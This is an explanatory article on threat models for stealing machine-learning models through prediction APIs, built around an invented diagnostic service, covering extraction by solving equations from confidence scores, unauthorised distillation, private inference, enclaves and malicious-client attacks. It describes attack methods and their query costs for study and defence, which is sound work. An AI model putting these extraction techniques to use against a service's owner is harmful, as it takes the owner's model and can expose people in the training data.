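# Data Owner, Model Owner, End-User and Adversary: A Threat Model for Model Extraction from Machine-Learning Services

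## Who are the parties to a machine-learning service, and what is a threat model?

A machine-learning service lets a company's customers use a trained model remotely. The customer sends an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a question in English, and receives the model's answer, while the model stays on the company's computers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML already offered such services in 2016, mostly for simple classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories. Most users of general-purpose language models in 2026 access them in the same way.

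However, each answer reveals a little about how the model works, and a customer who collects enough of them can build a copy. Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. Answers can also reveal traces of the training data, which may include medical records or private messages. How much this matters depends on who is sending the inputs, what they want and who would be harmed. Security researchers write down their assumptions about these questions in a threat model.

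In an invented example, a hospital group holds the records of many thousands of patients. Each record shows thirty measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood counts, and whether the patient turned out to have a certain disease. Under a contract with the group, a software firm trains a diagnostic model on the records and runs it on machines rented from a cloud company. Clinics that subscribe to the service enter a new patient's measurements, get back a probability of disease and pay a twentieth of a cent per query. One subscriber is a rival software firm that has registered as a clinic and wants its own diagnostic model without paying for records or training.

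### A model, its parameters and its training data

A trained model is a mathematical function. Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, write it as y = f(x; θ). Here x is the input, for instance one patient's thirty measurements, and y is the answer. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the numbers that determine how f turns x into y. If the diagnostic firm chose a very plain kind of model, a logistic regression, then f would multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results together with a constant, and squeeze the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

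f(x; θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The thirty weights w and the constant β make up θ, thirty-one numbers in all. A large language model has billions of parameters, but f, x and θ are related in the same way.

The parameters come from a training set, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)}, which pairs m past inputs with their correct answers. In the hospital group's records, each pair holds one patient's measurements and the eventual diagnosis. To train the model is to look for the θ that makes the average error over D as small as possible:

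J(D; θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The loss function ℓ is larger the further the model's answer is from the right one. A computer usually does the search by gradient descent. It repeatedly calculates how J would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers J. Before the search starts, the trainer chooses settings such as the step length (a hyper-parameter) and the general layout of the function (its architecture). For a language model, D is a body of text with no separate column of answers, and the model learns to predict which words come next.

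When training ends, θ stops changing and f can run without D. The hospital group could take its records back and the clinics would notice no difference. Different parties can therefore own the data and the model and keep them in different places, although θ was learned from D and may still contain information about it.

### What a customer buys

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined services that trained models for people who had data but no computing infrastructure, and then answered queries. A query is one input sent to the service, together with the answer returned. Both training and querying went through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program can use another. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training APIs from prediction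 APIs. The kind of adversary that concerns the diagnostic firm needs only the prediction API.

Of the five services in the 2016 comparison, BigML and PredictionIO let a user download the trained model. This is white-box access, meaning the user can read θ. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered black-box access, in which the user sees only the answers to queries, so even the person who had uploaded the data and paid for the training could not download the model. Google and BigML also let users charge other people for queries. Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries, and BigML's prices ranged from $0.10 to $5 per thousand, depending on the subscription. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) listed prices of $0.0001 per online query at Amazon and $0.0005 at Microsoft, while Google charged by the hour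 for each machine.

Services also differ in what they return. The simplest answer is a label, such as "disease" or "no disease". All of the 2016 services except PredictionIO added confidence scores, which are the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. These scores are useful to a clinic because a patient with a 51 per cent probability of disease needs different treatment from one with a 98 per cent probability. Some services also accepted incomplete queries, in which the customer leaves some measurements blank.

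Language-model services follow this pattern but complicate it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that takes a plain-language prompt and returns text, sometimes with probabilities for each word fragment, or token. The service charges by the number of tokens. Many customers share the same running model, and the timing of a reply can reveal information. A developer often stands between the company with the model and the user, and has built the model into an application with its own hidden instructions.

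### Extraction and distillation

Tramèr and colleagues define a model extraction attack as one in which an adversary with black-box access to a target model f tries to learn a second model, f̂ ("f-hat"), that closely approximates or even matches f. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, states that the attacker needs only the ability to send inputs and receive predictions, not access to the parameters or training data.

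For a logistic regression the attack is school algebra. Suppose the rival guesses that the diagnostic firm uses one. Each answer p then satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

and the rival knows both x, which it made up, and p, which it paid for. Thirty-one invented patients, chosen so that no equation merely repeats the others, give thirty-one linear equations in thirty-one unknowns. If the service reports its probabilities to enough decimal places, the solution is θ itself. At a twentieth of a cent per query the bill comes to less than two cents. Tramèr and colleagues carried out attacks on this principle against Amazon's service, with models in their own accounts standing in for a victim's, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

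Zhao and colleagues point out that the algebra becomes very hard to set up for deep neural networks. The rival can instead use a cruder method, which is to send many inputs, save the answers and train a new model on the pairs. The diagnostic model then supplies the diagnoses for training, as doctors did for the original model.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned the idea into a formal experiment, which makes every assumption explicit. The experiment fixes a family of possible models, a way of measuring the error of f̂ relative to f, and a tolerance ε. The adversary knows the family but not which member the server holds. It may query the server with at most Q inputs of its choice and must then produce f̂. It succeeds if the error of f̂ is no greater than ε. An attack counts as ε-extraction with confidence γ if it succeeds with probability at least γ against any model in the family. For a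 linear regression with d inputs, which is a weighted sum without the squeezing step, d + 1 well-chosen queries always produce a perfect copy (ε = 0, γ = 1).

This definition mentions neither the training set D nor permission, so it does not distinguish an adversary from a legitimate learner. Chandrasekaran and colleagues emphasize that their experiment closely resembles active learning, a long-established branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled. Any active-learning method that generates its own examples also works as an extraction attack, with the same number of queries.

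The same goes for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a student model that learns to replicate the abilities of a more powerful teacher without the cost of training from scratch. In the classical form, which *DistillGuard* (2026) traces to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. *DistillGuard*, which tests defences, treats distillation through an API as a different threat from recovering weights or architecture, and arguably a more practical one for language models, because it requires no knowledge of the target's internals and works with standard tools.

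Distillation becomes extraction, then, when the owner has not allowed it. Testing the student model alone cannot establish whether the owner gave permission. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, built a statistical test for whether a suspect model had learned from a particular teacher. They compared the suspect with models they had distilled from that teacher and with models they had trained independently. In a small preliminary study, the test identified every distilled model at a 2 per cent significance level. With a positive result, the diagnostic firm would know where the rival's model came from, but it would still need to check the subscription contract to determine whether the rival was entitled to train it.

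### What a threat model specifies

A threat model describes what needs protecting, who is involved and what the attacker is like. The things worth protecting are called assets. Rigaki and Garcia include the training set D and the model, both as a whole and in its parts (parameters, hyper-parameters and architecture). *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) adds trust boundaries, which are lines on a diagram that separate where one party trusts another from where it does not. Defenders put controls, such as passwords or encryption, at the weak points along those lines.

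Zhao and colleagues describe the attacker in the conventional terms of goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to build a model that behaves like the target, or to recover the target's exact parameters or samples of its training data. Knowledge is what the attacker has found out in advance, such as the type of model or the kind of data it was trained on. Capabilities are what the attacker can do, which depends on how many queries it can make, how much computing power it has, and whether it has its own data.

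*SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), splits these headings into seven entries that a researcher can fill in to describe an adversary. For the rival, the entries would be roughly as follows. Its objective is model extraction, and its role is that of a client. It is "honest-but-curious" rather than malicious, meaning that it sends ordinary queries and does only what the service expects of clients. It may or may not adjust later queries based on earlier answers. It has black-box knowledge of the model, with confidence scores. It can send a limited number of queries, and it has medical data of the right general kind, none of it from the hospital group's own records.

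According to Duddu and colleagues, extraction needs even less than this, since a client who receives only labels and never adjusts its queries meets the minimum requirements. They call a party "honest" as long as it follows the computation that its role prescribes, so the rival counts as honest even though it lied on its registration form. From the server's side, its queries may look much like a clinic's.

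Small changes to the threat model can reverse a finding. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* separates the query budget Q, the total number of calls the attacker can make, from the data budget N, the number of distinct inputs it has available. A rival with a hundred patient histories and money for ten thousand queries has N = 100 and Q = 10,000, and can do little with the extra queries except ask about the same patients again. The paper's experiments tested one defence, which alters how the teacher model picks its words, in several such settings, and whether it was judged effective depended on the assumptions. A claim that a service resists extraction is therefore incomplete unless it states both budgets and what the interface returns.

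The choice of whom to trust matters at least as much. Zhou and colleagues, who classified 120 studies of language-model services, found that separate research communities start from incompatible assumptions. Researchers who study model stealing treat the user as the attacker and the provider as the victim, while those who study cryptographic protection for queries worry that the provider may read them. Both groups can be right about the same service, so it helps to settle the list of parties before discussing any particular attack.

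### Four parties, and what passes between them

Rigaki and Garcia name four parties to a machine-learning service. The data owner is the person or organization whose data, which may be sensitive, was used to train the model. The model owner holds the rights to the trained model and decides who may query it. Rigaki and Garcia add that this party need not be the one that owns the data, and that some model owners are willing to disclose details of their models while others are not. The end-user, whom they call the "model consumer", sends inputs to the service and uses the answers. The adversary tries to learn something about the model or its training data that the owners did not mean to reveal. If the model owner does not use its own computers, there is also a platform provider, whose machines train or run the model.

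In the example, the parties are the hospital group, the diagnostic firm, the clinics, the rival and the cloud company. First, the hospital group sends its records to the firm, which cleans them into a training set D. The firm then loads D and a training program onto the rented machines, which compute θ. The cloud company's hardware then holds the model, and for a while the records too, although the company has no rights to either.

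To use the model, a clinic sends a new patient's measurements to the cloud machines, which evaluate f and return a probability. The clinic pays the firm, and the firm pays the cloud company. The clinic never sees D or θ, while the hospital group sees none of the queries and may not know who the subscribers are. Each query contains part of a patient's medical history, so the end-user discloses information as well as receiving it.

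The rival receives exactly what a clinic receives. Rigaki and Garcia include this possibility in their definition of an adversary, who may have the same access to the interface as any normal consumer and may have the model itself if the owner allows it. The adversary therefore differs from the hospital group, firm and clinic in being defined by its purpose rather than by its place in the flow of data. The rival is both an end-user and an adversary. Under the same scheme, a model owner or a platform provider can also be an adversary, and several parties can work together.

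The division into four parties is a logical one, as Rigaki and Garcia stress, and several of the assets may be held in one place. *Machine Learning Leaks and Where to Find Them*, their plainer account of the same survey, describes several hospitals that pool their data to build a model that predicts a disease. The worry is that somebody with access to the model could find out whether a given person had been a patient. Such an adversary might have no interest in copying the model.

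### How other papers draw the parties

Tramèr and colleagues describe fewer parties. In their diagram of an attack, a data owner has a model trained on its own data and lets others query it, so the data owner is also the model owner. This fitted the services of the time, whose typical customer uploaded a spreadsheet and got a model back. It also simplifies the question of harm, because the same party bears the loss of either the model or the data. When the hospital group owns the data and the firm owns the model, their losses can differ. A rival with a good copy takes the firm's customers, while the hospital group may lose nothing unless the copy exposes its patients.

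Even in 2016 the merged owner did not cover every case. Tramèr and colleagues list avoiding query charges as one motive for extracting a model from a service that doesn't allow downloads. A user of such a service supplies the data, pays for the training and must keep paying for each prediction. If extraction costs less than the future queries would, the user saves money by extracting the model, and the platform loses fees it had counted on to recover its costs. The attacker here is the person most people would call the model's owner. The term "model owner" combines the right to decide who uses a model with physical possession of θ, and these services had already separated the two.

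Chandrasekaran and colleagues include the missing server, which helps their data owner train f, stores the model and answers the queries. The server has no interests of its own, and the formal experiment assumes it keeps f safe. This assumption is reasonable for a study of what queries alone can reveal, but it excludes a server that looks at the records or at data about the clinics' patients.

In *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) survey hardware that protects programs from the computer they run on. Their main concern is a dishonest server, and they treat the platform provider as a separate party that the others commonly distrust. They divide data owners into those who contribute training data and those who send private data for the model to judge. They also list the training program as a separate asset, since it contains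 the hyper-parameters and often the trade secrets. For each arrangement, they ask whom each party has to fear, rather than listing an "adversary" as a party. In a service like the diagnostic firm's, the users and the firm fear each other, and both fear the platform.

"Data owner" has two meanings in this literature, which can mislead readers who compare papers. Duy and colleagues call a clinic a data owner, whereas Rigaki and Garcia call it a consumer and use "data owner" only for the hospital group. Protecting "the data owner" may therefore mean hiding a clinic's query from the firm, which does not protect the patients in D.

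Luqman and colleagues keep the same four roles but sort services by whether they have one or many data owners, and one or many models. A phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word from the typing of many users has many data owners and one model. The same would be true if five hospital groups pooled their records with the diagnostic firm. In their table of threats, most attacks on data, including attempts to tell whether a record was in the training set, appear only where there are several data owners. This seems to understate the risk when there is a single owner. A patient's presence in the records of one hospital group is no less sensitive, and an outsider can query the resulting model just as easily. Luqman and colleagues do list attempts to reconstruct training data for every arrangement, but they classify them as attacks on the model.

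Duddu and colleagues give the longest list, with eight roles along a pipeline. Data owners supply raw data, and a data provider gathers it and prepares it for training. A code provider contributes software libraries, and a model provider contributes an architecture or a partly trained model. The model trainer combines these, the model owner owns the result, a service provider puts it online and a client queries it. In this scheme, the patients are arguably the data owners and the hospital group is a data provider, whereas Rigaki and Garcia use a single term for both.

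Duddu and colleagues need eight roles because they also study sabotage during training, such as through a tainted software library or a doctored starting model. They assign extraction to the client alone, whom Rigaki and Garcia call the consumer, so most of the extra roles aren't needed to describe that attack. Four parties plus a platform provider are enough to describe a customer who copies a model, though not every way a model can go wrong.

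Language-model services also fit the scheme imperfectly. Zhou and colleagues identify five direct parties: the provider, the developer, the end-user, the outside sources whose web pages and files enter a conversation, and intermediaries such as resellers. They include suppliers of training data only in a sixth, indirect class. The role of data owner is now spread across a vast number of writers and publishers, many of whom never dealt with the provider. The main addition to the scheme is the developer. If the diagnostic firm had written careful instructions for someone else's language model instead of training its own, a rival that copied the product's behaviour would be taking something from two companies, and they might disagree about which of them was the victim.

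The table shows how the roles fall in some common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Data owner | Model owner | Platform provider | End-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital example | Hospital group | Diagnostic firm | Cloud company | Clinics, and the rival posing as one |
| Upload data, sell predictions | Uploading firm | The same firm | Cloud service | Paying customers |
| Upload data for one's own use | Uploading firm | The same firm | Cloud service | The same firm |
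| Several bodies pool data for a shared model | All contributors | The contributors jointly | Cloud company | The contributors |
| Model inside a phone app | Varies | App maker | The phone's owner | The phone's owner |
| Public language-model service | Writers and publishers of the training text | Model company | The same company | Developers and, through them, the public |

In a phone app, unlike the other cases, the user owns the machine that runs the model, so the end-user and platform provider are the same person, and the model owner has in effect given θ to every customer. Duy and colleagues cite a large study of such apps in which 41 per cent did nothing to protect the model, and 66 per cent of those that tried to protect it did so inadequately. An adversary who can open the file does not need to send queries, so Duddu and colleagues do not count it as extraction when a client already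 has full access to a downloaded model.

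## What does each party want to keep private, and from whom?

The diagnostic firm has good reason to hide its model from the rival, some reason to hide it from the cloud company, and hardly any to hide it from a hospital group that doesn't sell software. A list of secrets should therefore also name the people each secret is kept from. Duy and colleagues work with three assets: data, the trained model and the program that trained it. Dividing these further helps with extraction, because customers can learn how a model behaves without seeing θ, and because language-model services hide text that a simple classifier never produced.

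| Asset | Who wants it hidden | From whom | Harm if it gets out | Who may want to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records (D) | Data owner, and the people in the records | End-users, platform provider, other data owners | Exposure of patients or writers; lawsuits | Regulators and auditors |
| Parameters (θ) | Model owner; also the data owner, if θ carries traces of D | End-users, platform provider | Loss of the whole model at once; easier attacks on D | Auditors |
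| Architecture and training settings | Model owner | Rivals, platform provider | Rivals save the cost of experiments and can plan an extraction | A data owner checking how its records were used |
| The model's behaviour (which answers it gives to which inputs) | Model owner, but only in bulk | Rivals among the end-users | A competing copy | Every paying end-user |
| Hidden reasoning and instructions | Model owner, and developers who build on the model | End-users, rivals | A rival imitates the product or trains on the reasoning | End-users who want to check an answer |
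| Queries and answers | End-user, and the people the queries describe | Model owner, platform provider, other end-users | Exposure of patients, business plans or unpublished work | A model owner looking for abuse |

Duy and colleagues divide the data owner's demand into two parts. The programs that handle the records must keep them private, and the finished model must contain no information that could identify the people in them. The hospital group can try to enforce the first part through its contract during training. The second part concerns θ, which stays in use long after the group has taken its records back.

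In *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms*, Sharma and Chen (2020) describe methods that train on protected records but leave the labels readable to simplify the computation. These methods assume that the labels tell an adversary little more, which Sharma and Chen warn may not hold for some applications. It does not hold for the hospital group, because its labels are the diagnoses.

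The services of 2016 had nothing comparable to the hidden reasoning and instructions of today's language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company that runs the model may show customers only a summary of it, or nothing. The reasoning is valuable to anyone training a student model because it gives the steps that lead to an answer. Developers also add their own instructions, which may be most of what a small company has to protect if it has built its product on someone else's model. Customers have a fair interest in seeing this material, especially if they pay for the hidden reasoning by the token or have to justify a decision based on it.

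### The assets in the hospital example

The hospital group wants to hide its records from the clinics, the rival and the cloud company. It has to show them to the firm, and what happens to them after that depends on the firm. It cares about the parameters θ only for what they reveal about its patients.

The firm's main secret is θ, which is its product. It also has reason to hide the architecture, since thirty-one queries were enough for the rival only because it had guessed that the model was a logistic regression. The firm makes its money by answering queries, and each answer reveals some of the model's behaviour, so it can only hope to stop any single customer from collecting too many. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, consider model stealing most serious when the model is small, and note that the problem sometimes involves valuable training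 data that are hard to obtain. Both conditions fit the diagnostic firm.

The clinics want the firm and the cloud company to learn as little as possible about new patients. The answer needs at least as much protection as the query, because a 98 per cent probability of disease reveals more about a patient than a blood pressure reading does. Unless the other parties take precautions, the cloud company's machines hold nearly all of these assets at some point.

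Patients' data appears in both the training records and the queries, but patients don't sign the contract with the firm in either case. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how to hold the parties to a machine-learning system to account, gives a hospital patient as an example of an end-user. In the diagnostic service, the clinic sends the query on the patient's behalf, and their interests can differ. For example, a clinic might accept a cheaper subscription that lets the firm keep its queries, while the patient would have refused.

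Who hides what depends on the arrangement. If five hospital groups trained a jointly owned model on their combined records, each would hide its records from the other four and from the cloud company, but none would need to hide the model from its partners. Duy and colleagues contrast this with federated learning, where many devices each train a model on their own data and send a central server only the adjustments to θ. The participants hide their data from one another and from the server, and the server's owner may want to hide the model from the participants.

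### Where the interests conflict

*Machine Learning Governance* treats the relations between these parties as a game, because each party defines risk by its own goals and these definitions may conflict. It proposes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. For instance, the diagnostic firm decides what to charge and how many decimal places to return, and then the clinics and the rival decide which queries to send.

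The firm wants to keep its model private, but it earns money by selling the answers the rival needs to copy the model. Clinics need a probability and not just a label. However, doctors don't need the sixth decimal place of that probability, and the rival can use the extra precision in equations to recover the model.

The hospital group and the firm may disagree over what the firm should disclose about its use of the records. Suppose the contract allows the firm to train one diagnostic model, and the group later suspects that the firm has used the same records for a second product. To check, the group would want to see the second product's training set and training log. The firm would rather not show these, since they contain its methods and perhaps other clients' data. Rigaki and Garcia point out that attacks that reveal whether a model learned from certain data can also reveal unauthorized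 use of those data, so the group could use them to gather evidence. But a stranger could use the same attacks to violate the patients' privacy, and a model that resists them to protect the patients would also deprive the group of this evidence.

*Machine Learning Governance* adds a trusted arbitrator to the four-party scheme, who audits services and resolves ownership disputes. An arbitrator could examine the firm's training log without passing it to the hospital group. The survey also suggests that model owners collect evidence during training to support their claims later. Both proposals need the firm's cooperation, or a regulator who can compel it.

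Queries cause a third conflict. A clinic wants nobody at the firm to read its queries, but the firm wants to use them to find customers who are copying its model. A language-model company also wants to find people seeking help with crimes. If a firm keeps queries for these purposes, its customers must take its word that it uses them for nothing else, even if the firm is honest.

### The Copenhagen dispute

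A group of biologists were in this position in September 2026. On 23 September, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system comes from viruses that infect bacteria and includes a long array of DNA repeats whose layout resembles part of CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours to find it.

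Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had published nothing on them, but it had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with Claude in the process. The newspaper's story, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported the team's view that the announced finding matched its own work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Mestre's concern from the same story that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

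Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

CNN covered the dispute in October in Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN that drafts of his dissertation, kept on a private Claude account, described "essentially the same finding". He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately copied his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that human direction and existing knowledge had played a larger part in the search than the word "autonomous" implied. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

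There is some reason to think the two groups found the same thing independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", and earlier studies had already identified one of the enzymes involved. But outsiders cannot compare the two findings while the Copenhagen drafts remain unpublished, and they cannot search Claude's training set for the drafts. The public evidence does not strongly support either the suspicion or the denial.

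In the table's terms, Mestre feared that an end-user had become a data owner without agreeing to it. Anthropic's reply addresses both ways the drafts could have reached its biologists, through training and through staff who read transcripts. But Mestre cannot check the reply, just as the hospital group cannot check what the firm did with its records. He decided to stop using Claude, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

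### How private inference hides a query

Private inference, a family of cryptographic methods that let a model answer a query its owner cannot read, would make such assurances unnecessary. The simplest version uses additive homomorphic encryption. Sharma and Chen explain that this encryption lets anyone who holds the encrypted forms of two numbers, E(a) and E(b), compute E(a + b) without decrypting either. Adding w copies of E(a) gives E(wa), so they can also multiply a hidden number by a known one.

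That is almost all a logistic regression needs. The clinic encrypts a patient's thirty measurements with a key that it alone holds, and sends E(x₁), …, E(x₃₀). The firm's program multiplies each by the matching weight (scaled up to a whole number), adds the results and the constant, and obtains

E(w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + β) = E(w·x + β)

It then adds fresh randomness to the encrypted result, so that the result reveals nothing about the individual weights, and sends it back. The clinic decrypts w·x + β and converts it to a probability on its own computer. Neither the firm nor the cloud company has seen the measurements or the probability, and the clinic has not seen the weights.

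The cloud company has w in readable form, because the program needs it to do the multiplication. Sharma and Chen note that such unencrypted numbers must either be harmless to reveal or be masked in some further way. The protocol protects the clinic from both companies, but it does not protect the firm from its supplier, the cloud company.

It also does not protect the firm from the rival. The rival can send thirty-one encrypted queries about invented patients and get back thirty-one values of w·x + β, which give the same system of linear equations as before. The rival's job is slightly easier, because this protocol returns w·x + β directly and the rival no longer has to calculate it from a probability that the service may have rounded.

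Additive encryption is not enough for neural networks, which alternate weighted sums with steps such as replacing every negative number with zero, because it cannot determine whether a hidden number is negative. Many protocols therefore combine secret sharing with garbled circuits. In secret sharing, the two parties each hold a random-looking piece of a number. A blood pressure of 142, for example, might become 9,317 on the clinic's side and −9,175 on the firm's. Each party can add up its own pieces, and the two totals add up to the correct result, but multiplying two shared numbers takes much more work. The parties use a garbled circuit for the remaining steps. One party writes the calculation as a network of elementary logic gates and scrambles it, and the other runs the scrambled version without learning the first party's input.

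Sharma and Chen describe private inference as much simpler and more mature than private training, which hides the training records from the computers that train on them. Some private training methods reduce the overhead by dividing the work between two companies, assuming the companies never share their information with each other. If they do, both the records and the model are exposed.

### Clients who break the protocol

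These methods usually assume that the client is honest-but-curious and follows each step as written. In *Muse*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) object that a real service has many clients with different incentives, who can behave as they like. They built an attack that lets a client learn the model's weights by breaking the rules of the protocol, and it applied to many of the leading protocols of the time. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box extraction attack and worked on much deeper networks.

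Secret sharing makes this kind of cheating possible. The client holds one share of each value passed between layers, and a protocol designed for honest clients doesn't check that the client returns that share unchanged. By altering it, the client can insert values it chooses into the middle of the network, which an ordinary customer can't reach, and observe the output. A service that adopts encryption to protect its customers could therefore become much easier to copy.

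Lehmkuhl and colleagues' protocol, also called Muse, authenticates the shares so that a client cannot alter them unnoticed. In the phase that runs while the client waits, it was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than a comparable protocol that assumes honest clients. Overall, it was 13 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that withstood dishonest clients. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) also assumes a dishonest client, and aims to reduce the resources needed to what protocols for honest clients require.

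*Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, addresses the opposite danger, a dishonest server. A firm could answer a clinic's queries with a worse model that is cheaper to run, and the clinic would have trouble noticing because it cannot see the model. The protocol is meant to let the clinic verify the model's accuracy while keeping its queries private from the firm and the firm's model private from the clinic.

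Muse is secure in the sense that a cheating client learns no more than the answers to its queries. The rival registered as a clinic gets those answers anyway, so even a perfect protocol of this type would let it learn as much as an ordinary customer. Muse is still worth having because it blocks an attack that recovers the weights with up to 312 times fewer queries than extraction from the answers alone, but the rival can still use the slower method.

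### How trusted hardware hides a computation

Because this kind of cryptography is slow, many systems rely on special hardware instead. A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose memory other programs cannot read. In Intel's version, SGX, even the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, and the processor encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip.

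The clinic must still verify that it is dealing with a real enclave, which it does through remote attestation. The firm loads its program into an enclave on the cloud company's machine, and the processor computes and signs a fingerprint of the loaded program. The clinic's computer checks with Intel that the signature comes from a genuine chip and confirms that the fingerprint matches the program it expected. It then sends the query through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The enclave decrypts the measurements, runs f on them and sends back the encrypted answer.

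If all goes well, the cloud company does not learn the query, the answer or θ. The homomorphic protocol could not hide θ from it. Whether the query is hidden from the firm depends on the program, which the firm wrote. A fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the program, but the firm might have written it to send the firm a copy of every query. The clinic could rule this out by reading the code, but the firm keeps the code secret. Duy and colleagues describe this as a direct conflict between the two parties' security requirements.

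They also describe a system called Ryoan, which gets around this by placing the secret program in a sandbox, a second layer of software that controls everything the program can send out. The clinic then needs to verify only the sandbox. A later system, Chiron, uses the same idea to protect both a customer's data and a company's machine-learning program. This approach requires everyone to trust the sandbox and the chip.

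An enclave hides the contents of memory but not the pattern in which a program uses it. Duy and colleagues report an attack in which an observer inferred a protected model's output from that pattern alone. In the hospital example, the cloud company might learn a patient's result this way. Researchers have also recovered parts of models from cache timing and from the activity of shared graphics processors. A general-purpose defence, which rewrites a program so that its memory pattern is the same for every input, made programs 21.8 times slower on average. Most neural network operations already follow a fixed pattern, so a tool that altered only the exceptions slowed the networks by only about 17 per cent.

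Duy and colleagues found no commercial graphics processor with the features an enclave needs. This is a serious gap because large models run on such chips. Mo and colleagues already list NVIDIA among the manufacturers of trusted execution environments, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that sell them as a service.

Trusted hardware is arguably most useful to a model owner who puts a model on customers' phones. The app can store θ encrypted and decrypt it only inside the phone's protected area, so the phone's owner sees only the model's answers.

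### What neither method can hide

The rival had only that position. Private inference and trusted hardware conceal the computation between query and answer, but the end-user must still receive f(x), because that is what the service sells. An enclave answers the rival's queries as accurately as it answers a clinic's. Much of the research on confidential computation was not intended to prevent extraction through these answers. Most of the methods that Sharma and Chen survey are designed to protect against the cloud, on the assumption that the people who use the finished model are trustworthy.

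Encryption may help the rival by hiding its queries from the firm. A firm that can read its queries might notice thirty-one patients with impossible combinations of age and blood pressure. Under private inference it sees only encrypted numbers, so it cannot tell a clinic's real patients from a rival's invented ones. An enclave makes it easier to balance the clinics' privacy with the detection of abuse, since the firm could run an automatic check for abuse inside it and let the clinics verify that the check reports nothing else. Even without such a check, the firm still knows which account sent each query, when it was sent, and how many queries the account has sent.

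## What can an adversary with only a customer's access see, know and spend?

The rival has a login and a payment card, like any clinic. Whether it can copy the model depends on what the service returns, what the rival already knows and how much it can spend, and the last two can vary widely between customers with the same access.

A customer learns about the model only from its answers. Someone who breaks into the cloud company's machines and copies the file containing θ needs no queries, and ordinary computer security is meant to stop them. Other attackers measure the power a chip draws, or the radio waves it emits, while it runs the model. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) leave these "side-channel" attacks out of their survey of stolen image classifiers, because such attacks require different capabilities and aim to recover the exact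 architecture or parameters. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) note that a careful redesign of the system can close most side channels, but that customers can still copy a model as long as it gives genuine answers.

Researchers usually class timing as a side channel, but a customer can time the service's replies with ordinary access. A threat model should therefore specify whether reply times count as something a customer can see.

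### What the adversary can send and what comes back

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect queries. In a direct query, the adversary chooses the exact numbers x that enter the model. The rival can do this because it types in the thirty measurements itself. In an indirect query, the adversary supplies raw material M, a hidden program ex converts M into numbers, and the service returns f(ex(M)). Suppose clinics sent in doctors' notes and the firm's program counted how often certain words appeared. The rival could write any note, but it would not know which words the program counted, and many notes would produce the same counts.

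An adversary can sometimes copy a model even when the service hides its preprocessing. In 2016, Amazon's service by default sorted each numerical input into one of several bins that held equal shares of the training records, and it did not disclose the boundaries between bins. Tramèr and colleagues found the boundaries by varying one input until the answer jumped. They copied three models with the default preprocessing for between 3 and 15 cents each, using 278 to 1,485 queries, including those needed to find the boundaries. The boundaries also revealed how the values in the training data were spread.

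What the service returns matters more, at least for simple models. With confidence scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a two-class logistic regression. With labels alone, an older method that searches for inputs on the border between two answers needed about 2,050, or fifty times as many. They also tried choosing the inputs their current copy was least certain about. After 827 queries on average, that copy matched the target on more than 99 per cent of the inputs they tested. At the diagnostic firm's price of a twentieth of a cent per query, even 2,050 queries cost about a dollar. If the firm stopped reporting probabilities, its clinics would lose useful information, but the rival's expenses would barely rise.

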